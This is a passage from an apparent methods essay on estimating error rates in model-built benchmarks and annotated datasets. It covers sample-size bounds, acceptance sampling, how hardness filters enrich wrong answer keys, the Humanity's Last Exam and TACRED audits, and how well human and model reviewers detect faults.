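A simple remedy, which Lonkar also suggests, is the Bonferroni correction. It divides the permitted 5 percent failure rate equally among the 13 categories, so each bound may fail only 0.38 percent of the time. The bound for each category becomes U = 1 − (0.05/13)^(1/10), or about 43 percent. To lower this joint bound to 10 percent, reviewers would need 53 clean cases in every category, or 689 in all.

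The thirteen categories could not plausibly all have error rates near 43 percent. If each had a rate of even 10 percent, the chance of 130 clean cases would be about one in a million. A clean audit of this size is therefore strong evidence against faults that are common in every category, but only weak evidence against faults concentrated in one.

The right bound depends on when the reader chose the category. A reader who cared only about equivalences from the start can use 25.9 percent, but one who picks a category because it looks safe after seeing all thirteen results should use 43 percent.

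### Categories that miss the cause of error

Stratification is most useful when the error rate differs between strata. Stratifying by LiveMathematicianBench's logical categories makes sense for checking the thirteen writing prompts. But many faults probably depend more on the mathematical field, because fields differ in notation and assumed background.

Suppose that 8 percent of the theorems are algebraic geometry theorems, spread evenly over the logical categories, and that the pipeline garbles half of these. Every category then has an error rate of 4 percent. A sample of 130 would contain about ten algebraic geometry theorems and five faults, with no more than one or two faults in most categories. The reviewers might well conclude that the pipeline makes occasional random mistakes. If they had also recorded each theorem's field, they would have seen that about half of the algebraic geometry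 theorems in the sample were wrong.

*Clinical Intent Extraction* (2026) uses strata that are closer to the cause of the errors. Several models labelled passages of clinical text, and people then checked the labels, grouped by whether the models had agreed. The reviewers confirmed 88.4 percent of the 450 labels on which the models agreed and 60.4 percent of the 1,651 on which they disagreed. A builder can therefore direct most of the human effort to the disagreements, but the labels the models agreed on still need some checking because about one in nine was wrong.

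When categories overlap, a theorem with two labels is more likely to be sampled than a theorem with only one of them. Suppose reviewers read ten of 1,000 implications and ten of 50 uniqueness theorems. A theorem labelled only as an implication has a 1 percent chance of selection, while one with both labels has a chance of almost 21 percent. If each turns out to be faulty, the first represents about 100 theorems and the second about five. An auditor can correct for this by weighting each theorem by one divided by its chance of selection, or avoid it by giving every theorem a single main label before sampling. He and colleagues count a theorem once under each of its labels, so adding up their category totals would count some theorems twice.

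The strata may also come from the labels that the reviewers are checking. Suppose 40 of the 50 theorems labelled "uniqueness" really are uniqueness theorems, and 20 more are among the 1,000 labelled "implication". The classifier has missed a third of the uniqueness theorems, but a sample of ten from the implications has an 82 percent chance of containing none of the 20, so the audit would probably not reveal the problem.

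*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a small stratified audit of a model that graded facts from medical consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral. A clinician regraded 24 of the facts without seeing the model's grades. The clinician agreed with nine of those grades, but the agreement rate ranged from 10 to 75 percent across strata. The paper treats the separate rates as the result because the sample deliberately includes many facts that the model had called critical.

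The clinician moved 11 of those 15 "critical" facts down to "supporting", which is clear evidence that the model assigns the top grade too often. The audit provides much weaker evidence about whether the model graded some critical facts too low. The clinician found no such facts, but only nine of the 24 facts in the sample came from the two lower grades.

### Accepting or rejecting a batch

A builder sometimes needs a decision rather than an estimate, such as whether to release this month's items or repair the pipeline first. For this, they can use acceptance sampling, in which reviewers read n cases and accept the batch if they find no more than c faults. The US military originally used the method to check deliveries of equipment, and Klie and colleagues propose it for annotated data.

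To choose n and c, the builder first names an error rate that is good enough and one that is unacceptable. The builder also sets limits on the producer's risk of rejecting a good batch and the consumer's risk of accepting a bad one. Suppose 1 percent is good enough, 10 percent is unacceptable, and both risks should be at most 5 percent.

With no faults allowed, 29 cases are enough to keep the consumer's risk below 5 percent, but a batch with an error rate of 1 percent would then fail 25 percent of the time. Allowing one fault raises the required sample to 46 cases and lowers this producer's risk from 25 to 8 percent. Allowing two raises the sample to 61 cases and lowers the risk to 2 percent, which meets both conditions. The plan is therefore to read 61 cases and reject the batch if three or more are faulty.

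A spot check of ten items that allows no faults is also an acceptance plan, though a weak one. It rejects a batch with a 1 percent error rate 10 percent of the time and accepts one with a 10 percent error rate 35 percent of the time. If the builder responds to a failure by drawing another ten items without repairing the batch, a batch with a 10 percent error rate has a 72 percent chance of passing within three tries.

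Reviewers can often save effort by stopping early. In double sampling, they read a second sample only if the first is inconclusive. In sequential sampling, they decide after every case whether to accept the dataset, reject it or continue. Klie and colleagues simulated these plans on two datasets with known errors, treating a 1 percent error rate as good and 3 percent as unacceptable.

In CoNLL-2003, a dataset of sentences in which annotators had marked names, 6.4 percent of the sentences contained an error. A plan with a single fixed sample needed 585 sentences, whereas sequential sampling led to rejection after 92 on average. A set of IMDB film reviews had an error rate of 2.0 percent, between the two limits. The single sample required 682 cases and the best sequential plan 462, and the verdict varied from one simulation to the next. Estimating the error rate to within one percentage point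 would have required between 803 and 1,993 cases, depending on the dataset and the rate assumed beforehand.

A consumer's risk of 10 percent means that a batch at the unacceptable error rate passes at most 10 percent of the time. It does not mean that 90 percent of accepted batches are good, because if a pipeline produces mostly bad batches, many of those that pass will also be bad. To estimate how many items are faulty, a user still needs the counts from the review and a confidence bound.

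### How builders choose sample sizes

Builders seldom do any of these calculations. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets, 314 of which reported human annotation or validation. Only 18 percent of the papers with human annotation gave an error rate. The survey found 80 error rates, with a median of 6 percent, and 64 of them came from a subset of the data. The median sample was 200 cases, and the mean was about 1,306 because a few samples were very large.

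None of the publications justified its sample size statistically. Many builders checked a round number of items, such as 100 or 200, and others checked a fixed share, such as 5 percent. A fixed share makes little sense because precision depends mainly on the number of items checked. Five percent of 1,000 items is 50, too few to establish much, and 5 percent of 100,000 is 5,000, more than most purposes require.

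For a set of 1,000 cases with a true error rate of 5 percent, Klie and colleagues (2024) put the margin of error at about 4 percentage points with a sample of 100 and 2.75 with 200. They recommend inspecting at least 500 cases, or the whole dataset if it is smaller. At the same error rate, 456 cases would give a margin of about 2 points. They call their recommendation optimistic because it assumes that cases are independent. It also assumes that reviewers recognise the faults. In TACRED, a dataset about relations between people and organisations, a sample of 300 gave an error rate of 6.7 percent, but a later review of every case found 23.9 percent.

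The survey is limited because one author classified all the publications and could count only what the publications reported. Some builders may have checked more than they wrote down. But the survey covers fairly popular datasets from leading conferences and journals, and Klie and colleagues expect practice elsewhere to be worse.

By that standard, a benchmark of 177 items needs a full review, which LiveMathematicianBench had. Its reviewers also read about 130 samples of each type of intermediate output. That is well below the standard's 500, and too few unless the pipeline produced only slightly more outputs than they read.

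## Why a sample taken before filtering does not describe the released items

The LiveMathematicianBench reviewers sampled about 130 cases of each output from the middle of the pipeline. Later stages built on those outputs, and two filters discarded many of the finished questions. The error rate in the sample can therefore differ substantially from the rate among the 177 released items.

### Errors that accumulate across stages

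A pipeline might extract a theorem, recover the context, write the question with its key, and add the distractors. If each of these four stages works correctly 95 percent of the time and errors are independent across stages, the share of items with no fault is 0.95^4, or 81.5 percent. An auditor who checked only one stage would find an error rate of about 5 percent, while 18.5 percent of the finished items had at least one fault.

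Errors at different stages are rarely independent. A badly typeset paper may cause errors at every stage, and if the same 5 percent of papers account for all the errors, 95 percent of the items are sound. Errors could also fall on different items. For example, short theorems may lose their definitions when the pipeline recovers context, while long ones go wrong when the model writes the question. In the worst case, no item has more than one fault and only 80 percent are sound, which is close to the result if errors were independent.

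Whether the auditor should multiply the rates for each stage depends on what the reviewers compared. If they judged each stage only on its own work, a question that faithfully reproduces a garbled theorem would pass, so the auditor has to multiply the rates. If they compared each question with the original paper, the error rate for questions already includes faults from earlier stages, and multiplying would count those faults twice. He et al. do not say which comparison their reviewers made.

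Some of these faults, such as a wrong category label, do not affect the answer key, so the share of items with a wrong key should be lower than the share with any fault.

Suppose reviewers draw ten new cases at each of four stages, judge each stage only on its own work and find no faults. If errors are independent, the upper bound on the share of items with a fault at any stage is 25.9 percent, the same as for ten complete reviews of finished items that found no faults. The 40 separate judgements are better for locating a broken stage, but they don't give a tighter bound for the finished items.

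### How a hardness filter collects wrong keys

A hardness filter, such as LiveMathematicianBench's calibration stage, keeps the items that a chosen model fails, including those where the model was right and the answer key was wrong.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have a wrong key. The model matches the wrong key on 10 percent of those, so the filter removes 5 and keeps 45. The model also solves 70 percent of the 950 sound items, so the filter removes 665 and keeps 285. Of the 330 items left, 45 (13.6 percent) have a wrong key, up from 5 percent before filtering. The rate rises, although the filter creates no new faults, because it removes a larger share of the sound items than of the faulty ones.

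| Share of sound items the model solves | Sound items left | Items left with a wrong key | Share of wrong keys after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 45 | 8.7% |
| 70% | 285 | 45 | 13.6% |
| 90% | 95 | 45 | 32.1% |
| 98% | 19 | 45 | 70.3% |

The general formula is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the number of wrong keys per sound item. If the model matches a share m of the wrong keys and solves a share s of the sound items, then:

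odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (1 − m) / (1 − s)

In the example, the odds that an item has a wrong key start at 1 to 19. Filtering with a model that solves 70 percent of the sound items multiplies those odds by 3, and filtering with one that solves 90 percent multiplies them by 9. A stronger model therefore leaves a higher error rate among the released items. It probably also matches fewer wrong keys, because it reaches the true answer more often, and this raises the error rate further.

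Better models may also write better items, which would offset some of this. If a builder switched from a model that solves 70 percent to one that solves 90 percent, the share of wrong keys in the original pool would have to fall from 5 to 1.7 percent to keep the share after filtering at 13.6 percent.

The filter does not change the share of wrong keys if m equals s, as happens when the filtering model guesses at random. It can lower that share if the model that wrote the items also filters them, because the model may repeat its own mistakes, match many of the wrong keys and so remove those items.

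An auditor can still make some use of a sample taken before filtering by counting only the items that survived the filter. In the example, about 43 of the 130 sampled items would survive. If all 43 were clean, the upper bound on the error rate in the filtered set would be 6.7 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the unfiltered pool. With a model that solves 90 percent of the sound items, only about 18 sampled items would survive, and the bound would be 15.3 percent.

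The same filter makes some other faults less common. If a question's wording gives away the answer, the model will usually solve it and the filter will remove it. A sample taken before filtering would then overstate the rate of these leaks in the released set, while understating the rate of wrong keys.

A faulty grading program can have the same effect as a wrong answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes examples from JudgeBench, a benchmark where a model must pick the better of two responses. Each pair had to contain one response that a program had marked right and one it had marked wrong. In one mathematics item, both responses reach the correct answer, 14, but the program also required the letter of the chosen option five times in a row, and only one response complied.

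Another item asks for the geometric mean of 8 and −10. The program accepts 4i√5, which uses complex numbers, and rejects "undefined", the usual answer for real numbers. If the program had accepted both responses, neither pair would have qualified for the benchmark.

### The effect on LiveMathematicianBench

LiveMathematicianBench's filter removes fewer sound items than the simple filter, because it drops a theorem only if the calibration model solves both versions of its item, which differ only in their distractors. If the model solves each sound version 70 percent of the time, independently, it solves both 49 percent of the time, so 51 percent of the sound theorems survive. If it matches a wrong key 10 percent of the time, 99 percent of the theorems with a wrong key survive. A pool with 5 percent wrong keys would end up with 9.3 percent, compared with 13.6 percent under the simple filter.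 With a model that solves 90 percent of the sound versions, the figure is 21.5 percent. The two attempts are probably not independent, since a model that knows the theorem will tend to solve both versions, so the true effect should lie between the one calculated for independent attempts and the one for the simple filter.

Having two versions of an item can make a faulty distractor more likely to be released. Suppose one version of the divisibility item is sound, and the other has two correct options because it includes "divisible by both 2 and 3" as a distractor. The model solves the sound version. If it picks that distractor in the other version, the pipeline records a failure and keeps the faulty version. The rubric score does not prevent this, because the pipeline uses it only to choose between versions that the model failed.

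The stem-only filter probably also raises the share of wrong keys, because it removes items whose key matches a free answer, and a good free answer will seldom match a wrong key.

Nobody outside the project can calculate the actual effect, because He and colleagues do not name the calibration model or report how many items it solved. Their bar chart shows how the pool shrank each month, but it combines the stem-only filter and the hardness calibration into one step.

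He and colleagues have a good reply to these concerns, because people reviewed all 177 released items after the filtering. That review covered exactly the set that users download, so neither sampling nor later selection can distort its results. The remaining uncertainty is the detection rate, the share of faulty items that reviewers recognise as faulty.

In the first example, the filter left 45 wrong keys among 330 items. Reviewers would have to find and remove 30 of those 45, or 67 percent, to bring the share of wrong keys back to the original 5 percent. With the model that solves 90 percent, they would have to remove 40 of the 45, or 89 percent.

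Reviewers could check the surviving items more easily by reading the calibration model's answers. The model's answer differed from the key on every surviving item, and its reasoning may show which answer is correct. He and colleagues do not mention doing this.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions from many academic fields. Experts wrote the questions, unlike in the pipelines described here, but its builders did filter them against language models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) reports about 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which some 13,000 stumped the models and went on to human review. Reviewers did not have to verify the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

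A filter this strict could have turned even a low error rate among the submissions into a high one among the items that passed. If 3.2 percent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and the models' answers matched a tenth of those keys, about 2,000 of the 13,000 items that passed, or roughly 15 percent, would have had wrong keys. This is only an illustration, because the attempts may include several tries at the same question, and human reviewers then cut the 13,000 items to 2,500.

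After the release, the builders offered rewards for reports of faulty questions. They also audited samples of the questions and estimated an expert disagreement rate of 15.4 percent.

#### The chemistry and biology questions

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, published a more critical audit. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes the audit, which covered the 321 text-only questions in chemistry and biology. FutureHouse used its own literature-search agent and independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30 percent of the answers and supported about 50 percent. For the other 20 percent, the verdict depended on how one interpreted the question.

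One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The answer key was oganesson, an artificial element. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of it, that theory predicts it would be a solid, and that published figures for the noble gases on Earth exclude it. A model that answered radon, the rarest natural noble gas, would have been marked wrong, which would have helped the question pass the filter.

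FutureHouse blamed the errors in Humanity's Last Exam on the incentive to write questions that models get wrong. It released a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks, as The Decoder reported in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

Phan and colleagues responded by commissioning their own review of questions in biology, chemistry and health, and found that experts disagreed with about 18 percent of the answers. They argue that this level of disagreement is normal for expert-level benchmarks, since physicians, for example, often disagree on complex cases. They also report that the rate rises to 25 percent if one dissenting reviewer is enough to flag a question, which they consider close to FutureHouse's method. They have since announced a version called HLE-Rolling.

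Much of the gap between 18 and 30 percent may therefore come from how faults were counted. Neither figure is exactly the share of wrong keys, because a paper that contradicts an answer may be mistaken, and so may a dissenting expert. But even 18 percent is high for a benchmark on which the best models were scoring well under 50 percent.

#### The corrected version

*HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) re-examined all 2,500 questions. Outside experts first judged the question, the answer and the explanation separately. Several strong models then attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. This confirmed 668 questions without changes. For questions that looked repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections, models sometimes suggested others, and internal experts chose or combined them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The remaining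 689 stayed uncertain.

More than 668 of the original keys were right, because many revisions fixed only the explanation, which does not affect a model's score. Of the mathematics questions that did not pass the first stage, over 92 percent were properly posed and about 60 percent had a valid answer, while 37 percent had an invalid one.

One of the corrected answers shows how a wrong key gets through a hardness filter. The question was about speculative decoding, in which a draft model proposes words and a target model accepts or rejects them. The chance of acceptance depends on the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to a word, and is capped at 1. The question asked for the expected acceptance rate when the same model does both jobs. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1. The original key was "less than 1" because its author had allowed for small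 numerical differences between computer chip operations, so a model that applied the definition correctly would have been marked wrong.

Zhai and colleagues also tested models on the text-only questions before and after correction. For most models, the gain on the whole set is about 26 percent of the gain on the corrected questions alone, so the corrected questions, which had a fault in the question or answer, should make up about 26 percent of the set. The last column below uses that estimate to calculate the share of each model's failures on the original benchmark that fell on questions later corrected.

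| Model | Score on all original questions | Score on the faulty questions before correction | Score on the same questions after correction | Estimated share of failures on faulty questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 19.0% | 48.9% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 20.0% | 50.2% | 34% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 14.4% | 52.5% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 7.9% | 47.5% | 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 8.3% | 43.1% | 30% |

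If a builder had filtered the original benchmark again and kept only the questions that Grok 4.1 Fast failed, the share of faulty questions would have risen from about 26 to 30 percent. Filtering with Gemini 3 Pro, which scored twice as high, would have raised it to 35 percent. The formula predicts this pattern, but the effect is smaller than in the example because these models also failed most of the sound questions.

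The table probably overstates the effect somewhat. Zhai and colleagues treated repeated failures by strong models as a reason to recheck a question, so they were more likely to find faults in questions that models fail. Because models also suggested some of the corrections, the new keys may favour answers that models tend to give. The faults also include notation errors as well as wrong answers.

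None of these audits covered the roughly 57,000 attempts that failed the model filter, so they cannot show how much of the error rate that filter caused. Difficult questions are also harder to write correctly, and five minutes is little time to check one. Epoch AI's review of FrontierMath suggests that difficult questions can have a high error rate even when experts write them with great care.

### Filters that lower the error rate

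The simplest way to remove wrong keys is to reverse the hardness filter and keep the items on which a strong model's answer matches the key. In the example with 1,000 items, this would keep 665 sound items and 5 with a wrong key, an error rate of 0.7 percent. However, these are the items that the model already solves, so they make a poor test of that model.

A builder can counter this by giving the model different information at each step. The hardness filter tests the model without the source paper. A second filter then provides the paper and keeps the item only if the model's answer now matches the key. Suppose that, with the paper, the model matches 95 percent of the sound keys and 20 percent of the wrong ones. Of the 330 items that survived the hardness filter, about 271 with a sound key and 9 with a wrong key would remain, and the error rate would fall from 13.6 to 3.2 percent. AgentHop's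 agreement check with three models worked similarly.

A filter that compares each key with the answer a model gives with the paper at hand removes wrong keys only when they disagree with the paper. If the theorem in the paper is false, the model will probably agree with the false key. The filter also discards some sound items that are difficult even with the paper at hand.

A model's confidence can help people decide which items to check first. Zhai and colleagues compared models' confidence with how often their answers matched the key. On the faulty questions, the mismatch was much larger before correction than after. GPT-5.2's error fell from 63 to 28, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. An item is therefore a good candidate for review if several strong models confidently give the same answer and that answer differs from the key. But on questions with missing or contradictory information,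 the models were about 2 to 11 percentage points less confident before the repair than after.

Zhai and colleagues use these signals only to direct the experts' attention. They accept a question only with positive evidence that both the question and its answer are correct, so the absence of a known fault is not enough. They reason that including a faulty question distorts the scores, while excluding a sound one only makes the benchmark smaller. This rule is demanding, and it left more than a quarter of Humanity's Last Exam in the uncertain group.

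Some of the necessary data already exists for LiveMathematicianBench. Given the proof sketch as a hint, Gemini-3.1-pro-preview answered 57.1 percent of the 177 items correctly and missed the other 76. Many of those 76 may just be hard, but they are a good place for a reviewer to start looking for wrong answer keys.

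## How many faults reviewers and automatic checkers find

The bounds and estimates so far assume that a reviewer who reads a faulty item recognises the fault. Real reviewers miss some faults and sometimes object to sound items. Like a medical test, a reviewer has a detection rate (the share of faulty items flagged) and a false-alarm rate (the share of sound items flagged). An auditor who knows both rates can correct the number of faults reported.

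### Correcting for missed faults and false alarms

Call the true error rate p, the detection rate d and the false-alarm rate f. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer reports as faulty. The reported error rate, r, combines the faults that the reviewer caught with the sound outputs reported by mistake:

r = d × p + f × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for working out how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

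p = (r − f) / (d − f)

If reviewers catch 60 percent of faults and never raise a false alarm, a reported error rate of 2 percent means a true rate of 3.3 percent. The upper bound from a sample in which they find no faults rises in the same proportion, because it applies only to faults the reviewers would have noticed. For a sample of 130, it rises from 2.3 to 3.8 percent.

When faults are rare, even a few false alarms change the estimated fault rate a lot. If the same reviewers object to 1 percent of sound items, the 2 percent they report corresponds to a true rate of only 1.7 percent. If they object to 2 percent of sound items, the estimate is zero, since false alarms alone could account for every report. The formula fails when d equals f, as *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* explains, because the reviewers then report sound and faulty items equally often.

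*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that judged whether two comments from different reviews of a paper make a similar point. In a test set with known answers, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, a false-alarm rate of 3.2 percent. If the model labels fewer than 3.2 percent of the pairs in a larger set as similar, the formula gives a negative number, which the paper replaces with zero. The correction assumes that the model's detection and false-alarm rates hold for all 65,704 pairs in the study. Some of those pairs come from two human reviewers, but the test set contained no such pairs.

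When a checker reports no defects, dividing its count by its detection rate still gives zero, even if there are defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model that checked conversations with a transaction agent and found no defects in a batch where people confirmed 23. The model's detection rate was about 20 percent. An upper bound is more useful. If a checker with a 20 percent detection rate reports nothing in 130 cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 11.4 percent.

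The correction matters for a full review too. If LiveMathematicianBench's reviewers removed 12 faulty items and had a detection rate of 60 percent, the set originally had about 20 faulty items and still has about 8. If the detection rate was 30 percent, about 28 remain. If the reviewers had found no faults, the set could still contain as many as 3 faulty items at the 60 percent rate, or 8 at the 30 percent rate, at 95 percent confidence.

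### Planting errors to measure detection

An auditor can estimate how many faults reviewers catch by planting a specific fault in each of a set of outputs known to be sound. The auditor mixes these outputs, unmarked, with the ordinary ones and counts how many of the planted faults the reviewers report. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound outputs, which the auditor has checked with particular care, that the reviewers report as faulty.

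LiveMathematicianBench's false options, which come with notes on what was changed, are suitable for testing reviewers. An auditor could mark one as the correct answer and see whether the reviewers notice. This would measure how well they spot an altered constant or a dropped condition, but not a missing definition, which would have to be planted separately.

Medical journals have tested how many planted faults their peer reviewers find. Godlee et al. (1998), in *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, added eight weaknesses to a paper that a journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who sent back a report commented on an average of two weaknesses. Neither hiding the authors' names nor requiring reviewers to sign their reports made a significant difference to this number.

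Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, gave 607 reviewers at the *BMJ* three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29 to 33 percent of the major errors. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a slight effect. Cochrane, which pools the results of medical research, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

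These figures probably understate what an item-by-item audit would catch, because a journal reviewer has to recommend for or against publication, and one who has found a fatal flaw has little reason to list eight more. Detection also varied with the error and with the reviewer's recommendation. More than 60 percent of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed that its method of assigning patients to treatments was biased, compared with less than 40 percent of the others. But the reviewers were reading in their own field and still missed most of the major errors, so a benchmark builder should not assume a detection rate near 100 percent without measuring it.

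The measured detection rate is uncertain. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted faults, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36 to 81 percent, so a reported error rate of 2 percent could mean a true rate from 2.5 to about 5.5 percent, even before including the sampling error in the 2 percent. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected estimate and a way to allocate the cases with known answers that makes the interval shorter.

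### Agreement between reviewers

Builders report agreement between two reviewers more often than they report a detection rate, because they can measure agreement without knowing the right answer. But two reviewers can agree because they miss the same faults.

Two reviewers can agree perfectly and still miss most of the faults. Suppose 10 of 100 items are faulty, and three of the faults are obvious while the other seven take a long calculation to find. If both reviewers report only the three obvious ones, each detects 30 percent of the faults. They still agree on all 100 items, so their kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is 1.

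Klie and colleagues describe agreement as a measure of reliability, meaning that different people get the same result. Labels must be reliable to be valid, but reliable labels can still be wrong.

The overlap between two reviewers' findings can give a rough estimate of how many faults both missed, with a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 faults, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. The second reviewer caught half of the first reviewer's faults, so the second reviewer's 10 may be about half of all the faults, for a total of about 20. Together they found 16, which leaves about 4. The method assumes that every fault is equally easy to find. In the example with three obvious faults, it would put the total at three.

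### The TACRED labels

TACRED contains 106,264 sentences, each with two marked words or names. Crowd workers labelled how the two are related, choosing among 41 relations, such as city of birth or employer, and "no relation". TACRED's builders checked 300 randomly chosen labels and judged 20 wrong, an error rate of 6.7 percent. *Re-TACRED* (Stoica, Platanios and Poczos, 2021) later had new workers relabel the whole dataset and reported a rate of 23.9 percent, which is the share of the sentences it kept in which the new label differed from the old one.

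Chance cannot explain the gap. If 23.9 percent of the labels were wrong, a random sample of 300 would contain about 72 faults, with a standard deviation of about 7. The probability of drawing 20 or fewer is less than one in a hundred trillion. The original check's upper confidence bound is 9.6 percent, far below 23.9.

Either the first reviewers missed most of the faults, or the two groups applied different criteria. If the criteria were the same, the first reviewers found about 28 percent of the faults, a rate similar to that of the journal reviewers. Some of the faults were easy to miss. Three quarters of the changed labels had been "no relation", and a reader who sees no relation at first glance has little reason to look again.

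But Stoica and colleagues also changed the criterion. In the sentence "Holly shows off a few pieces of her jewelry", "Holly" and "her" refer to the same person, and the original guidelines were unclear about how to label such pairs. The new guidelines label them as identical. These sentences make up nearly 10 percent of TACRED, so this rule alone could account for almost half of the changed labels. Without them, about 12 percent of the labels would still differ, and a sample of 300 would contain 20 or fewer faults about one time in a thousand. They also redefined other relations. For example, an organisation now counts as located in a city if it has any branch there, not only its headquarters.

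An earlier audit, *TACRED Revisited* (Alt, Gabryszak and Hennig, 2020), kept the original guidelines. It ran 49 models on the dataset and gave trained linguists the sentences that at least half of the models got wrong. In the test portion, the linguists changed 960 of the 1,923 labels on these sentences, or 50 percent. They also changed 38 of 427 labels in a control group of sentences that most models got right. The 998 changed labels amount to 6.4 percent of the test portion, although the linguists read only 15 percent of it.

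Estimating the error rate for the whole test portion takes care because Alt and colleagues chose up to 20 control sentences for each relation. Only 20 of the 427 controls were labelled "no relation", by far the most common label in the dataset, and all 38 faults were among the other 407. If the unread sentences had the same error rates as the controls with the same kind of label, the overall rate would be about 7 percent, close to the 6.7 percent that the builders reported. However, "no relation" labels make up three quarters of the test portion, and a sample of 20 could contain no faults even if 14 percent of them were wrong. The linguists also read no sentences of medium difficulty. The true rate under the original guidelines could therefore be well above 7 percent, but much of the gap between 6.7 and 23.9 percent may come from the change of criterion.

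Two careful groups can disagree about the same sentence, such as one that describes a man named Gross as "a 60-year-old native of Potomac". The linguists labeled it with both city of birth and city of residence, because they thought "native" implied both. Stoica and colleagues ruled that "native" never justifies a residence label. Each group would mark the other's labeling as an error, even though agreement within each group was high, with a kappa of 0.87 for the linguists on the test portion and 0.77 for the later workers.

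The relabelling project also checked its workers with control sentences, which the researchers had already labelled. These made up one in five of the sentences each worker saw, and the researchers rejected workers who got fewer than 80 percent of them right. This removed about 10 percent of the workers, including some who had passed a demanding entrance test and then answered at random to save time.

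### Models as reviewers

A language model can check every item in a benchmark for a few dollars, so it is useful to know what share of the faults it detects. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, built BenchGuard for tasks in which an AI agent writes and runs code. It asks a model to compare a task's instructions, reference solution, grading program and software environment. In one scientific task, the instructions name one data file and the reference solution reads another. In a second task, the instructions ask for a list of chemical formulas, but the grading program looks for drug names. Several rounds of human review had missed both faults.

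The best test of BenchGuard used 50 bioinformatics tasks in which independent experts had corrected 24 problems. The best single model, Claude Opus 4.6, identified 13 exactly, or 54 percent. Five models together identified 20, or 83 percent. If the five had missed problems independently, they should have found about 23, so they tended to miss the same ones.

These percentages are shares of the problems that the experts found, and the experts also made mistakes. All five models reported that one reference solution drops two samples without the instructions mentioning it, but the experts overlooked this. In another task, the experts arguably corrected something that was not wrong when they added a requirement to answer with a decimal rather than a percentage, since the grading program accepts both. Tu and colleagues therefore describe the match with the experts as agreement rather than accuracy.

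Pooling five models also produced 383 findings for 50 tasks, and someone has to sort through them. Tu and colleagues reviewed the 272 that did not match an expert correction and judged 24 to be strong candidates. These 24 findings described five distinct problems.

Mathematical arguments are a harder test. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs written by models, had experts with doctoral-level training mark them, and asked models available in mid-2026 to judge whether each proof was valid.

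| Model | Flawed proofs rejected | Flawed proofs rejected for the right reason | Sound proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 73.3% | 55.1% | 21.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.6% | 55.8% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 49.0% | 39.1% | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 37.9% | 35.0% | 3.6% |

The models that caught the most flaws also raised the most false alarms. Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which repeated automatic checks had disagreed, so models should do better on ordinary material. Newer models probably do better still. Checking an item against its source is also a different task from the one in the table, because the model has the correct theorem to compare with.

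Even so, when faults are rare, most of a checker's reports can be false alarms. Among 1,000 items with 50 faults, a checker with GPT-5.5's rates would report 37 of the faults and 200 sound items, so only about one report in six would be right. A checker with Claude Opus 4.8's rates would report 19 faults and 34 sound items. People would have fewer reports to follow up, but 31 faults would remain.

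In this range, the correction formula is also sensitive to small changes in the false-alarm rate. The first checker reports 23.7 percent of the items as faulty, and the formula converts this back to 5 percent. If the checker's false-alarm rate on these items were 19 percent instead of 21.1, the same reports would give an estimate of nearly 9 percent. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) makes the general point that the estimate becomes unstable when the gap between d and f is small.

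Builders can run a checker several times to catch more faults. Kong and colleagues run their own trained checker eight times on each proof and accept the proof only if all eight runs accept it. This rule also rejects more sound proofs. If a single run rejects 3.6 percent of sound proofs and the runs are independent, the rule rejects 25 percent. Runs of one model are likely to repeat the same mistakes, so they catch fewer extra faults and raise fewer extra false alarms than independent runs would.

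#### Checkers that share the generator's mistakes

The same kind of dependence arises when the checker is related to the model that wrote the items. Suppose a pipeline produces 50 faulty items, and in 30 of them the writing model misapplied a convention that the checking model misapplies in the same way. The checker misses those 30 and catches 80 percent of the other 20, so it finds 16 of the 50 faults, or 32 percent. A test with planted faults could still give a detection rate of 80 percent if neither model would make the planted faults by itself.

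This is the concern with AgentHop, where GPT-5.4 both wrote the questions and prepared the guides that human auditors used. Using a model from another company helps, but models from different companies train on much of the same text. To measure the overlap, people have to find faults that the pipeline really made, without the checker's help, and then count how many of them the checker reports.

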